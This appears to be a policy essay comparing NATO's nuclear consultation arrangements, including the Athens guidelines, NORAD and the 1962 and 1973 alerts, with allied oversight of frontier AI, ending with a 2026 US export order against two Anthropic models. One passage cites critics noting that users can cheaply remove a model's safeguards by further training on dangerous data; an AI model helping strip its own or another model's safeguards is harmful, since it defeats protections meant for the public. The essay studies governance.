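# Nuclear Consultation and AI Deployment: Where the Comparison Fails and What Survives

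## How NATO allies are consulted on nuclear use, and five ways AI differs

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of North American and European countries, founded in 1949. Three of its members, the United States, Britain and France, have nuclear weapons. The others depend mainly on the American arsenal for protection, and since the 1950s they have asked for a say in how the United States would use it. The United States has kept the decision for itself, but it has promised to ask for their views before using nuclear weapons, if there is time, and a standing committee of defence ministers discusses nuclear plans.

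Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) want allies to have a similar say over a very powerful American AI system. Often they mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, although experts have never agreed on a definition. The proposal is appealing because, as with nuclear weapons, one country would hold something on which the safety of others depends. But nuclear consultation, to the extent that it works, does so because of particular features of nuclear weapons, few of which AI shares.

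### The president decides alone

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper reserving the decision for the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, which briefs American legislators, the president may ask military leaders for advice but does not need their agreement, and neither they nor Congress can overrule an order. An officer who doubts that an order is lawful can object, but the Service thinks this is more likely to lead to discussion and perhaps a changed order than to an outright refusal. Its account of the procedure mentions allies once, quoting the Department of Defense that "depending on the crisis situation, the President may consult with U.S. allies".

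Lack of time explains much of this. American planners built the system to respond to a surprise attack. A missile fired from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. That is too little time to consult an alliance. There could be time for consultation in slower cases, such as a war in Europe that escalates, a limited nuclear strike, or an American decision to use nuclear weapons first.

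The United States also keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025) examines whether the allies could stop the United States from using them. Formally they can, because NATO stated in a 2022 factsheet that a nuclear mission requires explicit approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, which decides by consensus, as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. In practice, Majnemer finds, most allies could do little. The United States holds the bombs, fits them with coded locks (Permissive Action Links), and could fly the mission with its own aircraft and escorts. A host country can do more where its own pilots would carry the bombs, as at Ghedi in Italy, because its government can order them not to fly. At Aviano, also in Italy, American crews would carry the bombs,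 so to stop a mission the Italian government would have to close its airspace or physically obstruct American forces.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

The allies regularly discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO set up in December 1966. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)*, a page updated in May 2026, every NATO member except France belongs to the group, defence ministers usually attend, and the secretary general chairs it. It covers nuclear policy, doctrine, planning, exercises, and the number and location of weapons. A High Level Group of senior officials from the capitals, chaired by the United States, advises it on these matters and on the safety and security of the weapons. When the High Level Group met on 6 May 2026 to prepare for the ministers' June meeting, NATO (2026) reported that the allies called consultation a cornerstone of the alliance's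 nuclear policy.

The allies originally wanted to own or control nuclear weapons jointly. In the early 1960s they debated a Multilateral Force and similar schemes for doing so, but none solved the problem of the American veto. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed a consultative committee instead. The archivist's introduction to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*, a volume of documents for the group's fiftieth anniversary, describes the change as a move from ownership and control towards consultation.

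How much the Nuclear Planning Group would matter in a war is uncertain. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels, 2022), a history that draws on declassified records, describes the Cold War group as a body for peacetime planning. Requests to use nuclear weapons would have gone to other committees, chiefly the North Atlantic Council, in which all members sit, or, after France left the integrated command in 1966, the Defence Planning Committee. NATO now describes the group as the forum for decisions in "peacetime, crisis and conflict". No crisis has tested this, and Kamp (2025), writing for the German Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the allies have largely ignored the question of which approval procedure should apply.

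### What ministers promised at Athens

The promise to consult dates from a meeting of NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962. In public, NATO (1962) announced little more than special procedures for exchanging information about the role of nuclear weapons. The ministers kept the substance in what became known as the Athens guidelines, and Michaels reconstructs their three cases:

- After a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO, the possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited".
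- After a large-scale Soviet attack with conventional forces, the ministers "anticipated" consultation.
- After a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, the decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the North Atlantic Council.

The promise to consult allies is firmer when more time is available, but it always applies only "time and circumstances permitting", and the United States judges whether they permit. According to a 1985 report for a US Senate committee, consultation is therefore not legally mandatory, and the American chain of command can release nuclear weapons without it.

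The guidelines also contained no procedure. In 1968 the secretary general, Manlio Brosio, sent the allies a questionnaire about who would consult whom, and in what order. The United States declined to answer it. Melvin Laird, the US defence secretary, told Brosio the following February that detailed procedures might paralyse the decision-maker and lead the Soviet Union to doubt that NATO could act. When the Canadian and British representatives suggested that the allies should be able to veto a use the president had already authorised, American officials objected that an enemy could then stop NATO's response by destroying a single channel of communication. The allies did secure an agreement, short of a veto, to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly concerned, meaning those on or from whose territory the weapons would be used and those supplying the warheads or the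 means of delivery. Donald Rumsfeld, giving the American position at a NATO meeting in 1974, said that consultation was not meant to develop a collective view.

Some allies shared the Americans' doubts about a veto. West German officials feared that a slow decision would let the fighting reach the interior of their country, and that giving too many countries the power to block nuclear use would weaken deterrence. In the 1950s, some in the Danish government did not want a part in the decision because the Danish public, once it knew of their role, would press them to refuse.

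NATO's exercises show what consultation would have looked like. In a 1975 exercise, commanders first sent a warning message and later a request to use nuclear weapons. The alliance's military representatives commented, the Defence Planning Committee discussed the matter, and the secretary general passed the allies' views to the nuclear powers. American officials worried about how long the messages took. Senior politicians often left their parts to stand-ins. In the closest real tests, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the worldwide American alert of October 1973, the United States informed its allies more than it consulted them.

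### Five conditions

Even this modest arrangement presupposes a good deal.

Nuclear use is rare, and everyone would recognise it. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and NATO calls the circumstances in which it might have to use one "extremely remote". A request would reach governments as a formal message about particular weapons. Ministers can therefore keep a procedure in reserve for one decision they may never have to make.

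The government that promises to consult its allies also owns the nuclear weapons and commands the people who would fire them, so a president who gives an assurance can have it carried out.

Nobody sells the weapon, so no customer loses a service and no shareholder loses money if ministers take another day to decide. Allies take part only as allies, not also as customers or investors.

A nuclear bomb is a physical object, kept under guard in one place at a time, behind a fence and a coded lock. A government that has consulted its allies about using it does not have to wonder whether someone else is using the same bomb.

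The allies also have at least some hours to consult. Ambassadors at NATO headquarters have to ask their capitals for instructions, and the capitals have to form a view. The ministers at Athens acknowledged that this takes time when they promised almost no consultation in the event of a nuclear attack.

### Forms of consultation

Governments can involve allies in many ways short of giving them a veto, and some of these ways need far more of the five conditions than others. The table lists the nine that matter for the comparison with AI.

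| Form | What happens | Nearest nuclear example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | The owner tells allies what the system can do and how it plans to use it | Briefings in the Nuclear Planning Group | An owner who knows the facts and will pass them on |
| Advance guidelines | Owner and allies agree rules beforehand on when and how to use the system | The Athens guidelines | Acts that people can describe in advance; an owner able to enforce the rules on its own staff |
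| Prior consultation | The owner asks allies for their views before a particular act, and still decides | The Athens promise for a limited attack | A rare, recognisable act; hours to confer; an owner whose word settles the matter; custody |
| Pre-delegation | Governments authorise a lower or joint command in advance to act without asking again | Emergency powers of the joint American-Canadian air defence commander, 1965 | A recognisable trigger; a chain of command |
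| Second key | The act is physically or technically impossible without an ally's consent | Two-key missiles in Britain | Custody above all; a rare act; time to turn the key |
| Standing oversight | Allied officials work where the system is used, inspect use as it happens and can sometimes stop it | None in NATO; international inspectors at civil nuclear plants come closest | A known place of use; an owner who admits them |
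| Pre-release testing | A government body examines a model before the developer releases it | None | A recognisable moment of release; custody until then |
| Incident notification | The owner promptly tells affected governments that something has gone wrong | None in NATO; the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is a relative | Incidents that people can recognise; an owner with a duty to report |
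| Co-ownership | Allies hold shares and votes in the body that owns and runs the system | The Multilateral Force, which NATO never built | An owner willing to divide its property; custody |

Prior consultation, the form people usually mean when they mention NATO, is the most demanding kind. It requires enough time for the message to arrive before the event. It also requires custody, because otherwise the owner may consult faithfully about its own copy of an AI system while somebody else uses another.

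Pre-delegation exists because there may be no time to consult. In 1965 Canada and the United States agreed on the emergencies, such as a Soviet attack on North America, in which the commander of their joint air defence would not need Canadian authorisation to use the nuclear weapons stationed in Canada. Agreeing in advance is still a form of consent, but it works only if the commander can tell from the facts that one of those emergencies has arrived.

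A promise to decide jointly gives an ally less control than a second key, though the two are easily confused. In a 1962 agreement that Majnemer quotes, the United States undertook to use the nuclear weapons in Italy "only in agreement with the Governments of Italy and the United States". This was far stronger than the Athens promise, but an American government could still have broken it and flown the weapons out, whereas a second key would have prevented their use.

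Several forms of consultation in the table hardly depend on use being rare or fast. Officials can share information, or work permanently where the system runs, without waiting for a special occasion, and co-owners can vote on policy at an annual meeting. NATO made little use of these forms beyond information sharing because it had no daily nuclear use to supervise and the United States did not want to share ownership of its weapons.

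### Five differences

The AI systems in question are frontier models, the most capable AI models existing at a given time. A developer trains a model on large amounts of data, and the training produces its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds the file of weights and has enough computing power can run it. Deployment means putting the model to work, whether inside the company, for selected users or for the public. Each of the five conditions then meets a difference:

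- Use is continuous. After deployment people and programs use the model all day, for purposes of every sort, and no official decides on any single use. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gained its first million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months.
- The owner is a private company. It holds the weights, employs the people who run the model, and decides when to train, release or withdraw it. A government can direct the company only through law, contract or persuasion.
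- The company sells access. It earns more as more people use the model, so every restriction has a price, and allied governments and firms are among the customers who bear it.
- The system consists of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them. A copy works as well as the original, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft. Once a developer publishes the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model, it cannot call them back.
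- The system can act faster than governments confer. A model that carries out a chain of actions by itself can finish a harmful one before ministers have read the first message about it.

None of these differences holds for every model at all times. A company that runs a model only on its own well-guarded computers has custody of the weights, somewhat as an air force has custody of its bombs, so the claim about copying concerns how easily custody fails. A model kept for internal work has no outside customers, so the claim about sale applies only after release. Private ownership and continuous use are harder to avoid, the latter because a frontier model that nobody uses is of little interest.

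### Daily use and single decisions

Three kinds of decision about a model, however, are as distinct as any in the nuclear case: starting a training run, releasing a model, and granting or withdrawing access for a group of users or a country. Identifiable people make each decision on a particular date, usually after some preparation, and a company makes only a modest number of them in a year. An allied government could comment on any of them beforehand if the company, or the American government, asked it to. These decisions differ from nuclear ones because the models are not state-owned and are sold in a market, but they are largely similar in being rare and leaving time for consultation.

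These decisions also differ in how reversible they are. A company can restore access it has withdrawn or take a model off its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights. In that respect, publishing weights is more like firing a weapon than stationing one.

The nuclear consultation procedure doesn't work for the daily use of AI, because there is no moment at which to start it. Allies can still influence daily use indirectly, through the rules on what a model may do and for whom. These rules change on particular days, so allies could be consulted before a change. A government with a say in the rules has some influence over millions of uses that it will never hear about.

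NATO allies also bargained over decisions that came before the order to fire, including the stationing of weapons on their soil. In the early 1980s, British officials weighed whether their prime minister should have to agree before American cruise missiles were dispersed from their bases in Britain. The Americans resisted, arguing that dispersal helped the missiles survive and that commanders already had authority for such measures. Michaels also describes an older American idea, from talks with Canada in 1951, that the two governments regularly compare their views of world situations that might lead to nuclear use, so that each would know the other's thinking beforehand. The arrangement was vague and committed neither government to anything, but regular exchanges of this kind suit a technology in constant use, such as AI, better than a consultation procedure triggered by a single act.

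### What critics of the comparison have argued

Scholars have argued for years over whether nuclear history has lessons for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on that history and sorts them by the problem they address: how governments first dealt with a new and transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. Consultation among allies is not one of the four. Hatz also lists obstacles to the comparison found in this literature. AI is software, it advances very quickly, private industry leads where states once did, outsiders can hardly monitor it, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they came to agree on those of the bomb.

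In this list, speed means how fast a single AI system acts, which prevents prior consultation. Hatz reviews a different concern in the literature, that AI progresses faster than institutions can follow, so a treaty may be out of date by the time it is signed. The speed of a single system would remain a problem even if research stopped tomorrow.

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Kahn and Horowitz argue that the strategic value of AI is "continuous", meaning that it rises gradually with performance, not that the systems are in constant use. By contrast, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old and crude one changes its position in the world. Kahn and Horowitz do not discuss what this difference means for consultation, but if AI has no such threshold, allies and Americans will have trouble agreeing which models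 are important enough to discuss. They allow that a future superintelligence might create a threshold by giving its maker a lasting lead, though they call the concept unproven.

Their other arguments concern control over who has the technology. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. They say AI has no comparable input, because advanced chips can be smuggled past controls, rivals will in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Companies also profit from spreading their models. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by the London institute Chatham House, makes a related point about inspection. Nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can measure, but software doesn't, so the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civil nuclear plants, would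 fail. Afina and Lewis prefer the model of a drug regulator, which approves products in stages.

In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Klyman and Piliero add that AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear work. A model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They count 51 notable machine-learning models that companies built in 2023 and two that governments built. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

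Most of this argument is about non-proliferation and inspection, or how to keep a technology from spreading and how to catch a rival who cheats. An ally who wants a say over an American system has a different problem. It does not need to detect hidden uranium, because the American government or company would be telling it about a system that both know exists. The objection that nobody can verify software is therefore much weaker here, though an ally would still like to know whether it has heard everything. The objection about private industry is stronger. Inspectors can be sent to a company as well as to a ministry, but the promise at Athens came from a government that owned the weapons it spoke about, and the American government does not own the models.

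Klyman and Piliero come closest to proposing consultation when they discuss restricting behaviour rather than technology. They cite the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which obliges each side to announce dangerous manoeuvres in advance, and suggest that governments could likewise notify one another of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They have adversaries in mind, but allies could presumably do at least as much.

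Hatz thinks the comparison still has value despite such differences. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary and has made ambitious proposals thinkable, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. These are fair points, but they don't establish that NATO-style consultation would work for AI, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to ask for it.

### Replies from nuclear history

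A better defence attacks the contrast itself, by pointing out that nuclear weapons never fitted the five conditions as neatly as the critics suppose.

Nuclear weapons are in use every day as a deterrent. NATO gives deterrence as the fundamental purpose of its nuclear forces, and they serve it by existing and being ready. Britain, for example, always has a nuclear-armed submarine at sea. Allies have a regular say over this permanent use through planning and exercises, without any request from a commander to fire a weapon. This is good evidence for advance guidelines and information sharing in AI, but not for prior consultation. The likeness is also limited, because deterrence is one posture that changes slowly, while a deployed model performs a huge variety of tasks for unconnected users.

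Private organisations also work on nuclear weapons. Contractors run the American weapons laboratories, and the University of California managed Los Alamos for more than sixty years. But the contractor works on a government site, on the government's weapons, for a single customer, and cannot decide to release a warhead. A state can therefore keep control of a technology that private employees develop, if it is willing to own the result. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that critics of the nuclear analogy argue from the fact that states held the risky nuclear technologies in the 1950s, while industry drives AI now.

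The nuclear energy trade offers a stronger reply, because commerce and conditions on use have coexisted there for decades. By Klyman and Piliero's count, the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the buyers agree not to enrich uranium or run heavy-water reactors. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, answers the objection that reactors are safely separate from bombs by arguing that most proliferation crises centered on a disagreement about where the line between them was, and that governments drew it through long negotiation. Governments might draw a line for AI as well, say between ordinary access and access to the most dangerous capabilities. Still, a reactor buyer who wants a bomb must take a further, conspicuous step with the fuel, while an AI buyer already has the capable system and only has to ask it for something else.

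Both nuclear secrets and AI models can be stolen, but a stolen model is easier to put to use than a stolen bomb design. Soviet spies obtained secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. Hatz reports that Ord, whose work she reviews, concluded from this that rival AI teams would learn the key ideas and stay close behind even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after it stole the design. Someone who steals a model's weights has no model left to build, but still needs computing power, which is for sale, though expensive for the largest models.

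Nuclear use and AI are most alike in speed, since ten minutes is too short to consult an alliance, just as ten seconds is. The Americans told their allies plainly that they would not consult them in a surprise attack, and the allies accepted it. As early as 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, proposed seeking agreement in advance on what to do in various circumstances. Allies can ask for the same with AI, and it may be the most they can get for actions that take seconds. But a president who has ten minutes after a missile warning can still choose not to fire, whereas an AI system may act without anyone in the company or the government having made a choice. The agreement would therefore have to cover what the system may do unattended.

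## Consultation under time pressure in the nuclear crises of 1962 and 1973

At Athens the United States promised to consult its allies on nuclear use only if there was time. No president has ordered nuclear use since then, so the closest evidence comes from alerts, when American forces prepare for a war that might turn nuclear. Smithsonian Magazine lists only four known worldwide increases in American readiness, including those during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. An alert endangers allies too, because the other side may respond to it. In both crises people made the decisions over hours or days, far longer than an AI system may need to act.

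### What the United States had promised Canada

Canada had a firmer promise of consultation than most allies. In May 1958 it exchanged notes with the United States on NORAD, the North American Air Defense Command, which put the air defences of both countries under an American commander with a Canadian deputy. Canada's foreign ministry wanted the Americans to consult Canada, not just inform it, even when action might have to follow almost at once. According to the final notes, quoted in *Confronting the 'Essence of Decision'* (Gladman and Archambault 2010), joint air defence made "the fullest possible consultation" more important. The two governments also agreed to consult before either declared an alert or raised its readiness. According to Ghent's *Canada, the United States, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, there was also an informal procedure under which the president and the prime minister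 would discuss the risks of any joint military step.

The Canadians knew the promise had limits. In January 1957 Arnold Heeney, their ambassador in Washington, acknowledged that there might be no time to consult before an alert if an attack seemed "a matter of hours rather than days".

When there was plenty of time, Canada could even stop a NORAD exercise. In 1959 NORAD planned a large exercise for October, with about 1,500 fighters. The planners moved the dates to avoid a visit to the United States by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Canadian prime minister, John Diefenbaker, still thought it too close to the visit and therefore provocative, and his government vetoed it.

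### Ottawa, 22 to 25 October 1962

President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and spent the next six days choosing a response in secret. At about ten in the morning on 22 October, the Canadian government heard that Livingston Merchant, a former American ambassador to Canada, would arrive that afternoon with an important message. The State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Canadian Prime Minister Diefenbaker and Merchant, October 22* records that the meeting began at 5 p.m. and lasted about an hour and a half. Kennedy announced his response on television at 7 p.m., so Diefenbaker had two hours' notice and spent most of it in the briefing.

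Merchant showed the photographs and read out the speech, which announced a naval "quarantine", or blockade, of Cuba. Howard Green, Canada's external affairs minister, asked why the Americans had not gone to the UN Security Council first. Diefenbaker did not see how a blockade would remove the missiles already in Cuba. Douglas Harkness, the defence minister, thought that an invasion was less likely to lead to general war than stopping Soviet ships. Merchant could reply, but he had no authority to reopen the decision, and the draft was open only to editorial changes. Diefenbaker objected to the words "dishonest and dishonorable", which described a statement by the Soviet foreign minister, and Merchant telephoned Washington and had the phrase removed.

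The other allies heard at about the same time. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, briefed the North Atlantic Council in Paris at 10 p.m., when it was still afternoon in Ottawa, according to the University of Toronto's *October 22, 1962*.

After the speech, NORAD asked through military channels for its Canadian units to match American forces, which had gone to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale from 5 (normal peacetime) to 1 (war is imminent). Harkness and the chiefs of staff agreed, but they were not sure who could give the order. Their emergency manuals, the War Books, contradicted each other. An old edition left the decision to the prime minister and cabinet, while a new one, which the cabinet had not yet approved, left it to the defence minister. Harkness went to Diefenbaker, expecting a formality, but Diefenbaker refused to decide until the cabinet met the next morning.

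Harkness then returned to the chiefs, who were in session until about two in the morning, and ordered the alert himself. By Ghent's account, the air defence units took almost every step the alert required, leaving out those the public or the prime minister would notice, such as an announcement and the recall of men on leave. The head of the navy had already, on his own initiative, ordered the Atlantic fleet at Halifax to get ready for sea.

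The cabinet met twice on 23 October and again the next morning. Most ministers knew only what they had seen on television or in the newspapers. Several were angry that the Americans had not consulted them, and some feared that an alert would provoke the Soviet Union. Diefenbaker telephoned Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, who told him that Britain had not gone on alert. By the end of the third meeting three-quarters of the ministers sided with Harkness, but the cabinet still reached no decision. That afternoon Harkness told Diefenbaker that American bombers and some naval forces had gone to DEFCON 2, one step short of war, and Diefenbaker gave way. He had withheld the formal alert for a little under two days. He announced it to the House of Commons on 25 October. Harkness told Ghent that he never informed Diefenbaker that the alert was already in force.

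The sources disagree about whether Merchant asked for the alert in person and whether the cabinet authorised it. Diefenbaker wrote in his memoirs that Merchant had made the request in person, but both Merchant and Harkness denied this. According to Ghent, Diefenbaker approved the alert without the cabinet. Gladman and Archambault, however, quote an American telegram of 24 October in which Canada's cabinet secretary says that the cabinet authorised it. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cuban Missile Crisis* gives the same date.

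Whether the secret alert took place matters more. Ghent relies on what Harkness and the chiefs told her in 1974, twelve years after the crisis, and Diefenbaker never believed the alert had happened. Gladman and Archambault write that the chiefs failed to act, and cite a diary entry of 25 October about repeated requests from NORAD's commander for higher Canadian readiness. But NORAD headquarters announced in January 1963 that Canadian units had been on alert since the crisis began. Most likely the units were largely ready but lacked the formal alert status that would have satisfied the Americans.

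The navy's part is less open to dispute. Canada's Atlantic fleet belonged to a NATO command with headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and a month earlier it had taken part in an exercise that simulated a very similar crisis. The fleet went to sea on the pretext of repeating that exercise "with the errors corrected". While the cabinet debated whether Canada should give military support, the fleet was already tracking Soviet submarines and watching the Soviet fishing fleet, which allowed American warships to move south to the blockade.

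### Washington and its allies, 25 October 1973

Eleven years later the allies had even less warning. On 24 October 1973 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Nixon a letter that the Americans read as a threat to intervene in the Arab-Israeli war. A small group of officials met that night for three and a half hours and drafted a reply in Nixon's name. Nixon was asleep at the time, according to the Christian Science Monitor headline *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. Early on 25 October, according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, ordered DEFCON 3 for American forces worldwide.

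A Soviet foreign ministry official writes in the Christian Science Monitor that Soviet intelligence quickly reported the alert and that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, met to discuss it at 11:30 a.m. in Moscow, which was 4:30 a.m. in Washington.

The British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, also learned of the alert early that morning, according to a question put to him in Parliament (Hansard, 1973). The member asked why he had told the House later that day that he had no information. British files released decades later show that the prime minister, Edward Heath, was angry. The Irish Times' *Heath angry at Nixon over nuclear threat to Soviets* reports from these files that the Americans acted without informing Britain or the other NATO allies. The two accounts are consistent if London heard only after the order had gone out.

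Canada did no better, despite its special agreement and its forces inside NORAD. The Americans neither consulted nor informed Canada's political leaders about a NORAD alert that necessarily included Canadian units. Ghent notes that the defence minister learned of the alert some hours after it took effect.

Records published by the National Security Archive show that allies in the North Atlantic Council complained to the American ambassador, Donald Rumsfeld, that they had received no advance notice of the 1973 alert. In London, a member of Parliament demanded that American forces in Britain never again go on nuclear alert without British permission. Douglas-Home refused to ask for that. He said the Americans would consult Britain before using their bases there for any purpose, but had to be free to alert their forces anywhere, as Britain might want to do itself. His answer separated using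 the weapons from preparing to use them, and most allies had been promised consultation only on their use. The distinction made sense for the Americans, but in 1973 they were using the preparation to send Moscow a message, and the allies shared the risk of how Moscow would react.

The allies settled the quarrel with a general promise to consult. In the Declaration on Atlantic Relations, which they approved in Ottawa in June 1974, they resolved to keep each other fully informed and to strengthen "frank and timely consultations" on their common interests. They recognized that events in other parts of the world, which would include the Middle East, could affect those interests. But the declaration did not specify when a government must consult or set a deadline or procedure, so it did not commit the United States to telling its allies before another alert.

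When Canada and the United States renegotiated the NORAD agreement in 1975, they included a more precise provision that Canadian forces would not go on alert at American command.

### How a joint command decides in minutes

NORAD is meant to deal with attacks that would leave far less time than either crisis did, so it does as much of the consultation as possible in advance.

Canadian and American officers work in one command, NORAD, and share the same warnings, so neither military has to wait for the other to pass on the facts. In October 1962 Frank Miller, the chairman of Canada's chiefs of staff, was in constant touch with the Americans through NORAD, while the Canadian cabinet relied on television.

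Under the 1958 agreement, the two governments also approved NORAD's wartime plans in peacetime, in a form that the command could carry out rapidly. Canada's chiefs of staff adopted rules in 1959 that let them order the two lowest alert states, "Discreet" and "Ready", and then inform the minister. Only the cabinet could order the three higher states. "Ready", the equivalent of DEFCON 3, meant cancelling leave, guarding bases, deploying alternate headquarters and bringing units up to wartime strength, but not mobilising the country.

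Pre-delegation goes furthest because it covers the use of weapons as well as readiness, as in the 1965 agreement on the nuclear weapons stationed in Canada. The governments have to define the emergency, say who may declare it and limit what the commander may then do. Much of the bargaining is over how to define the emergency. *No Annihilation Without Representation* recounts that in talks in the early 1950s, Canadian officials were willing to forgo consultation, and even notification, if the Soviet Union attacked North America or another NATO member. They had strong reservations about giving the same permission for a Soviet attack on American forces elsewhere.

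NATO set a similar condition for the American cruise missiles in Britain. Its supreme commander in Europe could disperse them on his own authority only if a nuclear attack appeared imminent. Otherwise, he had to consult the British government first.

Such rules fail when they leave a gap, as the NORAD agreement did in 1962. The agreement dealt with peace and war but not with DEFCON 3, which was somewhere in between, and referred to "appropriate authorities" without naming them. Gladman and Archambault think the gap was smaller than the people involved believed. In their reading, the 1959 rules were in force, so the chiefs could have ordered "Ready" without approval from the minister, the prime minister or the cabinet. Miller, who had been deputy defence minister when the rules came in, seems to have forgotten them. If this is right, much of the delay came from people not knowing the rules.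 The navy had rehearsed its part only a month before and had no such trouble.

Requests that needed new permission may have fared worse. According to a report that surfaced in February 1963, the Americans asked during the crisis for 640 flights over Canada with nuclear weapons on board. The Canadian air force recommended approval at once, but the government took four days to answer and then allowed eight. Harkness denied the story.

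### What an ally gives up

An ally that agrees to all this gives up its say in the particular case, including the chance to judge whether the emergency is real. Diefenbaker and several of his ministers thought the Americans had been overreacting to Cuba for years. They were probably wrong about the missiles, but their doubt was reasonable for a cabinet to raise, and it had little effect on what Canada's forces did. Ghent makes the strong claim that the Canadian military responded to a threat defined by the joint Canadian-American military, not by its own government.

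Parliament also loses some control. When asked on 23 October whether Canadian units had gone on alert, Harkness said that "by and large" they had not. This was technically defensible because there was no formal alert, but it misled the House.

The ally may also end up in quarrels it did not expect. Canada joined NORAD to defend North America against bombers, and in 1973 the arrangement drew its forces into an alert over the Middle East. Under pre-delegation, the ally gives up little if it would be under attack anyway and have nothing to deliberate about, but much more if the trigger is a distant crisis on which it might have taken a different view.

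Canadian governments took back some of the authority they had delegated. On 25 October 1962, with the crisis still unresolved, a cabinet committee approved the new War Book but required the defence minister to get the prime minister's approval before declaring "Ready". Gladman and Archambault call this a retrograde step because the new rules were meant to speed up the process. From the cabinet's perspective, it was a sensible response to a week in which the military had acted before the cabinet did. The 1975 change to NORAD also strengthened political control.

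### Whether time was the real obstacle

The United States had six days in 1962, so lack of time does not explain why it failed to consult. Gladman and Archambault attribute the failure mainly to secrecy, because the Americans wanted to announce the blockade before the Soviet Union knew that they had found the missiles. Merchant gave Diefenbaker the same reason. Harkness, no critic of the Americans, remembered it as the best-kept Pentagon secret he had known.

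But by Ghent's account Kennedy had warned Macmillan of a coming crisis three days before he informed the other allies, although Merchant said that Macmillan was hearing the news at the same time as Diefenbaker. Even to Macmillan, Kennedy explained why he had to decide alone and did not ask for advice. Secrecy also ended with the speech, and the crisis went on for most of another week. Ghent writes that in that time Kennedy did not contact Diefenbaker, and the secretaries of state and defence did not contact their Canadian counterparts. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, later explained to Ghent, "We did not want multilateral management of the Cuba crisis." Kennedy also despised Diefenbaker, and the administration assumed that Canada would fall in line.

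Lack of time was a better excuse in 1973, when officials had a single night to decide. Still, a telephone call takes minutes, and Kissinger had a confidential channel to London. On 6 October, the day the war began, he gave the British ambassador his general strategy "for the Prime Minister only", according to a transcript at the Nixon Library (1973). By late October he was furious with West European governments for not supporting American policy, which is unlikely to have made him more willing to consult them.

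An ally could also influence American decisions within hours when Washington needed something from it. On the evening of 22 October 1962 the Americans were pressing for a NATO-wide alert, which in Britain would have required a royal proclamation and a call-up of reservists. Macmillan refused, telling NATO's supreme commander that mobilisation had sometimes caused war. The next day the commander reported that he had persuaded Washington to be more reasonable. Britain had no more time than Canada, but the Americans could not mobilise British reservists without the British government's consent.

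A fast-moving crisis can therefore prevent prior consultation, while rules and joint staff settled beforehand can keep working. The United States will have time to consult its allies before an AI model is released, as it had in 1962, but time is not enough. Allies will also need either a rule that obliges Washington to consult them or something that Washington cannot do without.

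## The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two AI models

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls, the licensing rules for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, against a particular frontier model. As in the Cuban crisis, a few officials in Washington made a decision that affected allies within hours, but this time the decision was about models owned by a private company.

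### Mythos and Fable before the order

Anthropic had released the first Mythos model in April to a small group of organisations, saying it was too dangerous for the public. Mythos could find software flaws that specialists had missed for decades and link them into a working attack. Defenders wanted it so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The first users were 12 American companies, and about 40 more followed. Foreign governments and businesses then asked for access.

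*The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction in Fortune by Herrera and Nolan (2026), reports that Anthropic gave the government the names of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved them. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to the Washington Post, the affair damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

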